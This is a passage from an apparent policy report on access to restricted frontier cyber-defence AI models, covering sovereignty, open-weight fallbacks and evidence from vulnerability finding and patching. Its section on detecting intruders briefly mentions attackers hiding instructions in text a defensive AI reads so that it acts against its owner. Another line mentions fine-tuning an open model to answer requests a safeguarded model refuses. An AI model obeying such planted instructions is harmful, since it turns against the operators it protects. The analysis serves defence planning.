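Defenders of early, unequal access can also argue that it protects everyone through shared patches. By the start of June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. The philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged to be just, and Project Glasswing might pass that test if the patches reached the weakest organisations.

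But repairs to a member's own systems do little for anyone else. AllMind reports that Mythos exposed hundreds to thousands of vulnerabilities of low to moderate severity across major US banks. Even the software repairs take time. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now disclosing, verifying and patching flaws, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*.

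Attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix, so a utility that takes a year to install a patch may face more danger during that year than if nobody had found the flaw. To benefit the least advantaged, a programme would have to help them install patches as well as help large companies write them.

Finally, a fair procedure can hurt people by being slow. If a panel took 90 days to compare applicants, even those whose claims nobody disputed would go without the model for that time, while attackers could continue to act. One solution would be to admit the undisputed cases immediately and reserve the full procedure for the rest. Informal decisions can also be slow. ENISA waited about five months even though there was no published procedure.

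### Is it fair to help only democracies?

Many of these complaints come from democratic governments or their advocates. If the complaints succeeded, access might become fairer among democracies while people elsewhere still had none. Most of those people are unjustly denied a say in who governs them, and it would also be unjust to refuse to protect their hospitals for that reason.

A limit based on democracy is easier to defend for the model itself than for the protection it makes possible. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep the model from an autocratic government's security services, but a manufacturer can patch a hospital's software in that country without giving the government anything it could use for spying. Georgieva's point about weak links also applies, because banks in democracies exchange payments with banks in non-democratic countries.

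Some people may prefer to argue from rights, which individuals hold whatever their form of government. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (*Access to Generative AI*, 2026) argue that access to a technology tends to change from a privilege into a right once people cannot take a meaningful part in society without it. They are writing about generative AI in general, and hardly anyone needs a restricted cyber model to take part in society, but everyone needs water and electricity. A person in an autocracy therefore has as strong a claim to a working water supply as a person in Denmark, and that claim is much stronger than any claim to Mythos 5.

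## The case for not depending on foreign models

Even if the US government agreed to share American models fairly, a later administration could change the terms. People who favour self-reliance therefore argue that a country should not base its defence on a model another government can withdraw.

### Reactions to the June 2026 directive

After the directive of 12 June, many European politicians said their fears of an American "kill switch" had come true. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes the European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier: "Europe must be able to act on its own terms." The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis said Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models or would "face digital colonization", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody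 had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify.

Newsday (2026) reported from the G7 summit that President Macron called the American move "strictly nationalist" and warned that US companies could lose value if access were switched on and off. He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the directive, so he may have raised it only on the sidelines. Macron also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

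The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubts that the directive was aimed at Europe. It thinks officials were probably responding to a safety problem with the only legal tool available, and points out that Americans lost the models too. This is plausible, but it does not make dependence safer, because an ally can do little about a dispute between Washington and Anthropic even if it stays on good terms with Washington.

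The harm from a cut-off depends on what the model was being used for. If a manufacturer loses Mythos 5 halfway through a search of its software, the flaws it has already fixed stay fixed, and an 18-day interruption delays the rest by about 18 days. If a grid operator relies on a model to watch its network for intruders, it loses that protection at once. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that few European operators were in this position in June, because American models were not yet deeply embedded in the continent's public administration or critical infrastructure. The danger will grow as more operators adopt the models.

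"Self-reliance" can mean training a frontier model, running models on domestic machines, or having domestic staff who can test and adapt models. These options differ greatly in cost.

### Training a frontier model

The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues for the most ambitious option, in which Europe develops its own models. The council thinks it would be risky for Europe to leave model development to others and build only applications, and it wants France and Europe to reserve some of their public computing power for frontier research.

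Woodward and Rogoyski consider training a frontier model out of reach for almost every country. They report that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020. If this growth continues, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. That figure includes energy but only the share of the chips' cost that matches the part of their working life used by the run, whereas a newcomer has to buy the whole cluster. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

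A large European country could afford to train one frontier model, but keeping up would be much harder. At one model a year, starting at $1 billion, four training runs would cost about $23 billion in total if the cost per run rose 2.4-fold each year, and about $60 billion if it rose 3.5-fold. These totals could be too high, because growth may slow as developers run short of power, capital and data, but they also leave out researchers, who account for a quarter to a half of development costs.

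Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes roughly an eighth as much. South Korea shows that a modest budget can pay for training a large model. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters on at most 1,536 Nvidia accelerators in about 73 days, which would cost about $8 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per accelerator per hour. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that tracks government-backed AI projects, finds that all government-backed models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, according to its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

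*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the think tank CNAS, also cites an estimate that the United States and China have ninety per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. The estimate comes from a June 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, so it is well over a year old. That analysis counted computing clusters by the country that hosts them, so some of the remaining ten per cent may belong to American companies.

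The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 and thinks no coalition of middle powers could approach that. Much of this money pays for serving customers, so a country would not have to match it to train one good model.

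Even if a European company built a frontier model, most European countries would still depend on a foreign supplier. A Finnish utility that used one from the French developer Mistral could at least rely on EU law, but the Finnish government could not keep the model running if Mistral withdrew it.

### Running models on domestic machines

Running a trained model is much cheaper than creating one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building enough domestic capacity for sensitive government and infrastructure work would cost a country from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

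The hardware needed for the open-weight model Kimi K3 suggests that this is realistic. Twenty accelerators with 140 gigabytes of memory each could just hold its 2.8 terabytes of weights, but the model also needs memory for users' requests and enough speed to answer many at once. Its maker, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 accelerators. At $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, the same price as in the large cluster above, one such installation would cost about $2 million to $3 million, and $100 million would buy between 30 and 50 of them.

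A small buyer would pay more per chip, and would also need electricity, staff and a second site in case the first failed. Actual budgets vary widely. CNAS lists $97.1 million for a Spanish health project that has its own AI supercomputer and offers free support to companies and researchers. It lists $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators, though that sum may cover much more than the hardware.

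Moving an American company's servers to Europe would not end Europe's dependence on that company. *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a proposal of this kind. The French AI and Digital Council thinks that hosting could give France some leverage in negotiations but would not prevent a cut-off. The June directive applied to Anthropic wherever its customers were, so service from a server in Vienna would have stopped too. To keep a model running, a country needs its own copy of the weights, on machines run by people who do not take orders from the supplier or its government.

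Those machines would still contain imported accelerators. If the United States stopped selling them, the installed ones would keep working, but the country could not easily expand or replace them. This would happen more slowly than losing access to a model in an afternoon, leaving time to find another supplier.

### Testing and adapting models

A government that holds a model's weights also needs people who know what the model can do. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and a supply of skilled staff cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data, costs single-digit millions per model.

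Fine-tuning can make up for some of a weaker model's disadvantages. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and the model performs below the frontier. But after the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, it did this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. The example shows that a government can improve a model for a narrow task without sending secret documents abroad, although translation is a different task from cyber defence.

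A national cyber agency with an open-weight model could train it to answer the security requests that Fable 5 refuses, though an attacker could do this too. The agency would then need to control what the model can access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend giving AI agents limited logins, separating networks, and recording enough activity to notice when an agent misbehaves. An organisation can learn to take these precautions without owning a frontier model.

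Staff may be harder to find than money. The French AI and Digital Council says developers have very few places in France to work at the frontier of AI apart from Mistral and AMI Labs. It hopes American restrictions on foreign nationals will persuade some of those working in the United States to leave.

The table compares the three options, using Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimates.

| Form of self-reliance | Cost | What the country keeps after a cut-off | What it still needs from abroad |
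|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster; over $1 billion per run by 2027, and rising | A frontier model, as long as it keeps paying to stay there | Accelerators |
| Running models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Any model whose weights it holds | Accelerators and newer models |
| Testing and adapting models | Tens of millions a year, plus single-digit millions per adapted model | Staff who can choose and adjust a replacement | Models to work on |

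### What governments are building

On 3 June, before the directive, the European Union proposed new laws on chips and on cloud computing and AI. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it was too risky for Europe to rely on others for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). The plan's figures include €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and data centres called gigafactories, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that they are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to attract.

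The plans for the gigafactories are firmer. On 30 July, EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven of them (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). ERA Portal Austria (2026) puts the public money at up to €10 billion, with at least €20 billion expected from private investors. Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 processors, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Colossus 2 in the United States already has about 550,000.

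Bids were originally due on 12 November. The organisers later moved the deadline for one of the two parts of the competition to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The winners should start operating within 18 months of selection, so most will probably not be running before the second half of 2028. They will also depend on American hardware. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure it.

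Britain is investing in the cheaper forms of self-reliance. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it has committed £2 billion to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) in the first year. Britain's main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to build a national open-weight model, due in late 2026. The government does not claim that these measures will bring Britain level with the American developers.

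CNAS counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries and the EU by mid-2026. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company, so at least half of all these projects have an American partner. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April, but some of these projects may have undisclosed partners.

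### Open-weight models as a fallback

Because almost no country can train its own frontier model, most plans for self-reliance depend on weights that others have published. Once a government has stored a copy, nobody can switch it off. CEPA considers this one of the main attractions of open models and argues that the June ban helped create demand for them.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback for security-critical work. They want governments to store the weights and have machines ready to run them, because a government can close a hosting service as well as a developer's own. They also recommend practising the switch regularly. A utility that has never tried its fallback may discover during an attack that the model cannot read its logs.

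However, the stored model does not improve, and the producer states can block new ones. China could restrict its companies' future releases, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In July 2026, reports that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models led to two protests from industry.

On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the US government on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It accepted stricter rules for models that a company in a hostile country controls or operates remotely, but argued against applying them to published weights that an American company hosts itself. The distinction also makes sense for infrastructure operators in other countries. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on an isolated machine does not send its data to Beijing, but it still has to test the model for hidden faults.

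Two days later a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and the Linux Foundation published a joint statement defending open weights on security grounds. The group argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The June cut-off supports the argument about single points of failure. The need to match attackers is a less convincing reason to publish new weights, because attackers can also download them and remove their safeguards.

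Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who want to run open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, did not sign the original statement and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

Many countries that use open-weight models still rely on American companies. Of the 25 national projects that disclosed their base model, publicly or to CNAS's researchers, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent from such projects before 2025 but are now used in six countries. A government that wants a fallback from both the United States and China could store models from each, with Mistral as a third source.

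### Whether a second-best model is good enough

A fallback model is useful only if it is capable enough for defensive work. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a model behind the frontier can handle much of a defender's routine: sorting through logs, writing rules to detect intruders, deciding which patches to install first, and reviewing code. They cite no trial of these tasks, but their view is consistent with the AI Security Institute's search of its own cloud systems, in which even the weaker models were useful. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

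Routine monitoring also suffers most from a sudden cut-off. Searching for unknown flaws benefits more from the best model, but it can usually wait a few weeks. A stored open-weight model is therefore good protection against an interruption like the one in June. An operator could check this by running last month's alerts through both the stored model and its current one, and counting the real intrusions each missed.

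A copy of an open model gives much weaker protection against a cut-off that lasts for years than against a short one. Attackers would get newer models while the defenders' copy stayed the same, and flaws the old model could not find would accumulate. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a capability "a floor, not parity". How far it falls below the frontier will depend on the gap between open and closed models, which has varied.

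Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". If the gap stays small, countries can do well by adopting whatever is available. If it becomes large while progress is fast, the United States will have more reason and more power to restrict access, and stored weights will be less useful just when a country needs them most. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 meeting that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. A strong second supplier in another democracy would help most if progress was fast and the gap large, but somebody would have to pay for it while the gap was still small and the need less obvious.

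### Negotiating for access instead

The United States Studies Centre in Sydney thinks Australia should concentrate on shaping how the United States shares its models. It considers the cost of training a frontier model prohibitive and notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models. It also argues that performance matters so much in national security work that a country should want the best model as soon as possible.

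The centre wants Australia to ask for priority access for trusted allies, or for a system that gives the most powerful models only to security agencies and vetted defenders. It also supports investment in data centres, specialised training data and critical minerals, and expects Australia's new AI Safety Institute to help test models. Apart from training, its programme overlaps a good deal with Woodward and Rogoyski's.

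The plan's weakness is that it depends on the US government keeping its promises. The centre itself quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy, who expects American licensing to be informal and without consistent rules. Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview. Its defence minister, Richard Marles, dismissed the June export controls as "teething problems", though he also wanted the country to "build some agency" in AI.

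In July the EU published a plan for AI and cybersecurity that consisted mostly of recommendations and also relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). ENISA then waited until September for Mythos 5. An open-weight model on a domestic machine could not have replaced Mythos 5 for the hardest searches, but European operators could have used one for routine work in the meantime without asking permission.

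## How much frontier models add to the defence of infrastructure

The case for access assumes that frontier models make their users' systems safer. Software companies have published plenty of evidence that the models help them find flaws. There is less evidence for each later step of defence, and the strongest results still come from controlled tests and pilots rather than wide use in infrastructure, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

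### Finding flaws

AI systems were finding real flaws before Mythos Preview. Google's Big Sleep, an agent built by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, found its first in late 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2025 it identified a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite that only attackers had known about, and that the developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. The DARPA competition that ended a month later tested systems that could also write patches.

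Project Glasswing worked on a much larger scale. Its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

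In October Anthropic said that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can check only the open-source findings, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without announcing it.

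Finding more flaws does not prove that the new model is better at finding them. The research group Epoch AI reviews the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

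Epoch had no good test of how well models find flaws, so it counted the vulnerabilities that 21 organisations published. The number of serious ones was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing members had also just received up to $100 million in credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four false positives, and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Aisle, a startup whose business is repairing software flaws, tested eight small open models on code containing well-known flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All of them detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system,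 including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, according to the free-market think tank R Street. These models had an easier task than Mythos Preview because Aisle had already picked out the relevant code.

R Street uses Aisle's results to argue that restricting Mythos does not stop attackers, so defenders should have it. But if cheap open models find the same flaws, defenders can use them too, and lose less by going without Mythos. The argument for wide access is stronger if Mythos finds more flaws than the open models do.

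### Deciding which flaws matter

Epoch thinks the practical advantage of Mythos Preview is mostly that it produces fewer false positives and judges severity better. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw really works. It can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks decide which minor flaws to fix.

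Anthropic reported that by 22 May Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 per cent) deserved the high or critical rating. The model was therefore good at recognising flaws but overrated the severity of more than a quarter of those checked.

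The share of checked findings that were real had risen to 94.2 per cent by November. Cornelißen notes that this figure covers only about 17 per cent of all findings, and that the findings counted as real include duplicates and flaws the maintainers decline to fix.

Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave 51.3 per cent those ratings. A rating that marks nine flaws in ten as high or critical is little help in choosing which to fix first. Of the 34 flaws that Anthropic's open-source scanner reported to curl, the project's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and they had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

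Models can produce fewer false findings when they are told about the system they are searching. At Palo Alto Networks, about 30 per cent of the models' findings were false at first, but the rate fell as the company taught them about its environment, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). A grid operator could likewise tell any model which machines control substations and which do not.

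VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But defenders look for flaws to fix them before anyone exploits them, so a low number could also mean the programme is working.

### Writing patches

Models can write patches quickly. In November, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had built working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws and written a patch for each, in one run that cost $1.2 million (Markovic, 2026, *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*). That is about $1,270 per flaw, much less than a skilled engineer would cost if each flaw took a week or two.

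People still have to check the patches. The Hacker News cites work by the software companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can create new security risks. CSIS mentions experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10 per cent of cases. Faulty patches matter more in a power station than in a web browser, because they can cause the outages they were supposed to prevent.

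Companies that fix their own code have moved fastest. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, its users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7. That model was on general sale, so the result is evidence that AI tools are valuable, but not that restricted ones are.

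Progress in open-source software has been much slower because many of its maintainers are volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. VulnCheck gives a much lower rate, with 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, or less than 1 per cent. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while 629 also includes flaws that maintainers patched without answering the report. The 37,966 findings also include many that maintainers could not have fixed because Anthropic had not yet reported them. The 12 per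 cent is therefore the fairer measure of repair, though it still means that most reported flaws had no known patch.

Even before reports reach the maintainers, there are too few people to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was getting so many.

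Anthropic has started to fund fixing software vulnerabilities as well as finding them. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching and attempts to automate patching, according to TNW (2026).

### Installing patches

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates. With a forged certificate, the attacker could run a fake banking site that looked genuine. The library's developers have patched the flaw, but Anthropic's figures don't include how many devices run the patched version.

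Infrastructure operators have few staff and old equipment, so they struggle to install patches quickly. CSIS expects some old control systems to need custom repairs. It sees some hope in the move to cloud services, which can give a small organisation the same protection as a large corporation. That could help protect a waterworks' billing system, but not a ten-year-old controller at its pumping station.

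Operators may also get less time to install patches before the details of a flaw are published. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software. It will publish the details 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. Even if a manufacturer writes a patch in two weeks, a treatment plant that has to wait for a planned outage to install it might miss both deadlines.

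Glasswing's best-documented successes come from companies such as Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. These companies have their own source code and large engineering teams, and can update many of their products remotely. When Anthropic added organisations in power, water and healthcare in June, it gave no results from those sectors. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, for evaluation. A hospital that runs other companies' software on old machines can't expect to repeat Mozilla's results just by getting the same model.

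### Detecting intruders

Much of the evidence on detection concerns AI in general. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that used security AI and automation extensively saved more than $2 million per breach on average and contained intrusions faster. The study predates the models in dispute. Organisations that buy such tools probably also have better security teams, which may explain part of the difference.

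Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case chosen by the model's maker, and it doesn't show whether an ordinary fraud-detection system would have caught the transfer.

Researchers have tested models much more thoroughly on attack than on defence. Only one of the tests in Epoch's index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, focuses on defence. In it, a model reads reports about attackers' methods and has to write rules that would detect those methods in system logs. Britain's NCSC has published a plan, called Cyber Shield, for AI agents that would look for weaknesses and defend systems in real time.

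Letting a model respond to an attack is attractive mainly because it is fast, but in a power station a wrong response could be worse than a slow one. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

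Their paper is mainly about using AI to run infrastructure, but a security agent that can disconnect a controller can also cause an outage. CSIS adds that attackers can hide instructions in the text a defensive AI system reads and make it act against its owner. An operator can reduce both risks by allowing the model only to raise alarms, but staff must then be available at all hours to respond.

### The "basics first" objection

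Sceptics say that defenders lack basic security more than they lack frontier models. TrustedSec's *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* accepts that Mythos is a real advance, but rejects the idea that the average organisation's main problem is now AI that exploits unknown flaws. In the AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed, attackers needed only unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects AI to first expose organisations that have neglected the basics.

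Staff are scarce too. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that access and training will not solve all the operators' old problems, and that many operators also need workers who understand how to protect physical systems. A model might correctly report that a valve controller accepts commands from any machine, but someone has to know how changing that will affect the water pressure.

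*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes trailing-edge organisations, which have too little money and too much old equipment to use AI in defence. Woodward and Rogoyski adopt this idea and also cite Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each side to build and manage the organisation it needs. On this view, a frontier model could make a large bank safer but leave a rural hospital worse off, because the hospital's attackers would improve while its defences stayed the same.

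Anthropic's own advice to defenders supports the sceptics to some extent. The company recommends tightening default settings, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping thorough logs, because these measures help even if a patch is late. They also work against attacks nobody has seen before. An intruder who uses an unknown flaw to enter an office network still can't easily reach pumps that are on a separate network.

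But the objection is weaker for the companies that make the equipment. A utility with strong passwords can still lose control of a device through a flaw in its login software, which only the manufacturer can fix. If more operators secured the easy ways in, attackers would also have more reason to look for unknown flaws. The NCSC tells organisations to fix the basics, but it also says that defenders need to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do.

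### A backlog of 5,400 flaws

A hypothetical example shows when a better model helps and when something else would help more. A large electricity company uses a model to search its own software and network settings. The model finds 500 serious flaws a month, but the company's engineers can fix only 50, so the backlog grows by 450 a month, or 5,400 a year.

Suppose an attacker could use one in ten of these flaws to cut off customers' power. If the engineers choose flaws at random, they fix five dangerous flaws a month, or 60 a year. The number of dangerous flaws fixed equals the number of repairs multiplied by the share of repairs spent on dangerous flaws. The table shows what happens over a year if the company changes either factor.

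| Change | Flaws found | Repairs | Dangerous flaws fixed | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 600 | 60 | 5,400 |
| A model that finds twice as many flaws | 12,000 | 600 | 60 | 11,400 |
| Twice as many repair staff | 6,000 | 1,200 | 120 | 4,800 |
| Better ranking, so that half of repairs go to dangerous flaws | 6,000 | 600 | 300 | 5,400 |
| Better ranking and twice the staff | 6,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 4,800 |

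The model that finds twice as many flaws only makes the list longer. Better ranking helps more than any other single change, and combining it with more staff lets the company fix every dangerous flaw found, though 4,800 others remain. But better ranking stops helping once every repair goes to a dangerous flaw. If 100 of the 500 monthly flaws were dangerous, the company would fix only 50 of them even with perfect ranking, and would have to hire people to fix the rest.

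Finding more flaws leads to more repairs when engineers have time to spare. If an old model found 30 flaws a month and the engineers could fix 50, a new one that found 60 would raise monthly repairs from 30 to 50. Mozilla seems to have been closer to this position than most open-source projects, since it fixed all 271 flaws it reported.

A better model can also save the engineers time by producing fewer false reports. Suppose five engineers have 800 hours a month between them, and need 4 hours to check each report and another 12 to repair each real flaw. If every report is correct, they can make 50 repairs a month. If 30 per cent of the reports are false, they can make about 45. If a better model lowers that share to 10 per cent, they can make about 49.

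Fewer false reports help more if checking takes longer than fixing. If checking took 12 hours and fixing took 4, the same improvement would raise repairs from about 38 to 46 a month. A model that wrote reliable patches could raise repairs further. If it cut the repair time from 12 hours to 4 while checking still took 4, and every report was correct, the engineers could make 100 repairs a month, the same gain as from doubling the staff.

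The backlog does not by itself make the company less safe, because the flaws were there before the model found them. It becomes dangerous if someone steals the list, attackers find the same flaws, or someone publishes them. If an outside team reported all 500 flaws each month and published any still unrepaired at a deadline, about 450 would become public every month in the long run. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 wouldn't change that number, but would give the company less time to protect itself in other ways.

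*Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a follow-up to the Epoch review by one of its co-authors, predicts that AI will eventually favour defence. Limited labour has meant that people have looked at only a small sample of the possible flaws. If attackers and defenders can both search thoroughly, they will find many of the same flaws, so repairs will remove flaws that attackers would have found. But the post predicts a rough transition in 2026 and 2027 because organisations are slow to install patches.

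### What a convincing test would measure

To find out whether frontier access protects infrastructure, researchers could randomly assign 120 utilities and hospitals to three groups of 40. The first group would get the restricted frontier model and the second the best model on general sale, with the same computing budget and number of engineers. The third would use the same model as the second but spend part of its computing budget on repair staff. Keeping total spending equal would avoid the problem Epoch found in the Glasswing figures.

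After six months, the researchers would count the serious flaws each organisation had fixed on its running systems, and any outages the repairs had caused. Professional testers who did not know which group an organisation belonged to would then try to break in. The researchers would record how often the testers succeeded and how long the defenders took to notice.

Counting real intrusions would be more persuasive than simulating attacks but would need a much larger study. If 5 per cent of operators suffered a serious intrusion each year and access halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 operators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Project Glasswing had accepted only about 200 organisations by June. With simulated attacks, about 40 organisations in each group would be enough if testers got into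 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other.

Most operators didn't have the best model, which weakens any objection they might have to a trial that denied it to some of them. The 150 organisations that Anthropic accepted in June had to meet its security requirements before they got access, so some could have served as a comparison group while they waited. But the first to qualify were probably already better defended, which would make the model look more useful than it was. If Anthropic expands the programme again, it could avoid this bias by admitting qualified organisations in random order and asking all of them to report their repairs from the day they apply.

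## How quickly attackers catch up

A six-month trial would last about as long as freely available models take to match the best closed ones at hacking. This catch-up time matters to every position on access. If it were a few weeks, keeping a model from attackers would achieve little, and an ally that received it three months late would get something attackers already had. Countries could then defend themselves with open-weight models and worry less about how American companies choose their partners. If it were several years, restricting models would protect people for much longer, but whoever controlled the best ones would have lasting power over everyone who needed them.

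In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up so far that nobody could still reserve these capabilities for well-meaning users. Measurements since then mostly put the catch-up time at four to seven months. That is long enough to help a defender who gets a model immediately, but may be too short for one who has to wait.

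### Measuring the gap

Researchers estimate the gap by giving open and closed models the same tasks, looking for an earlier closed model that did about as well as the best open one, and counting the months between their releases.

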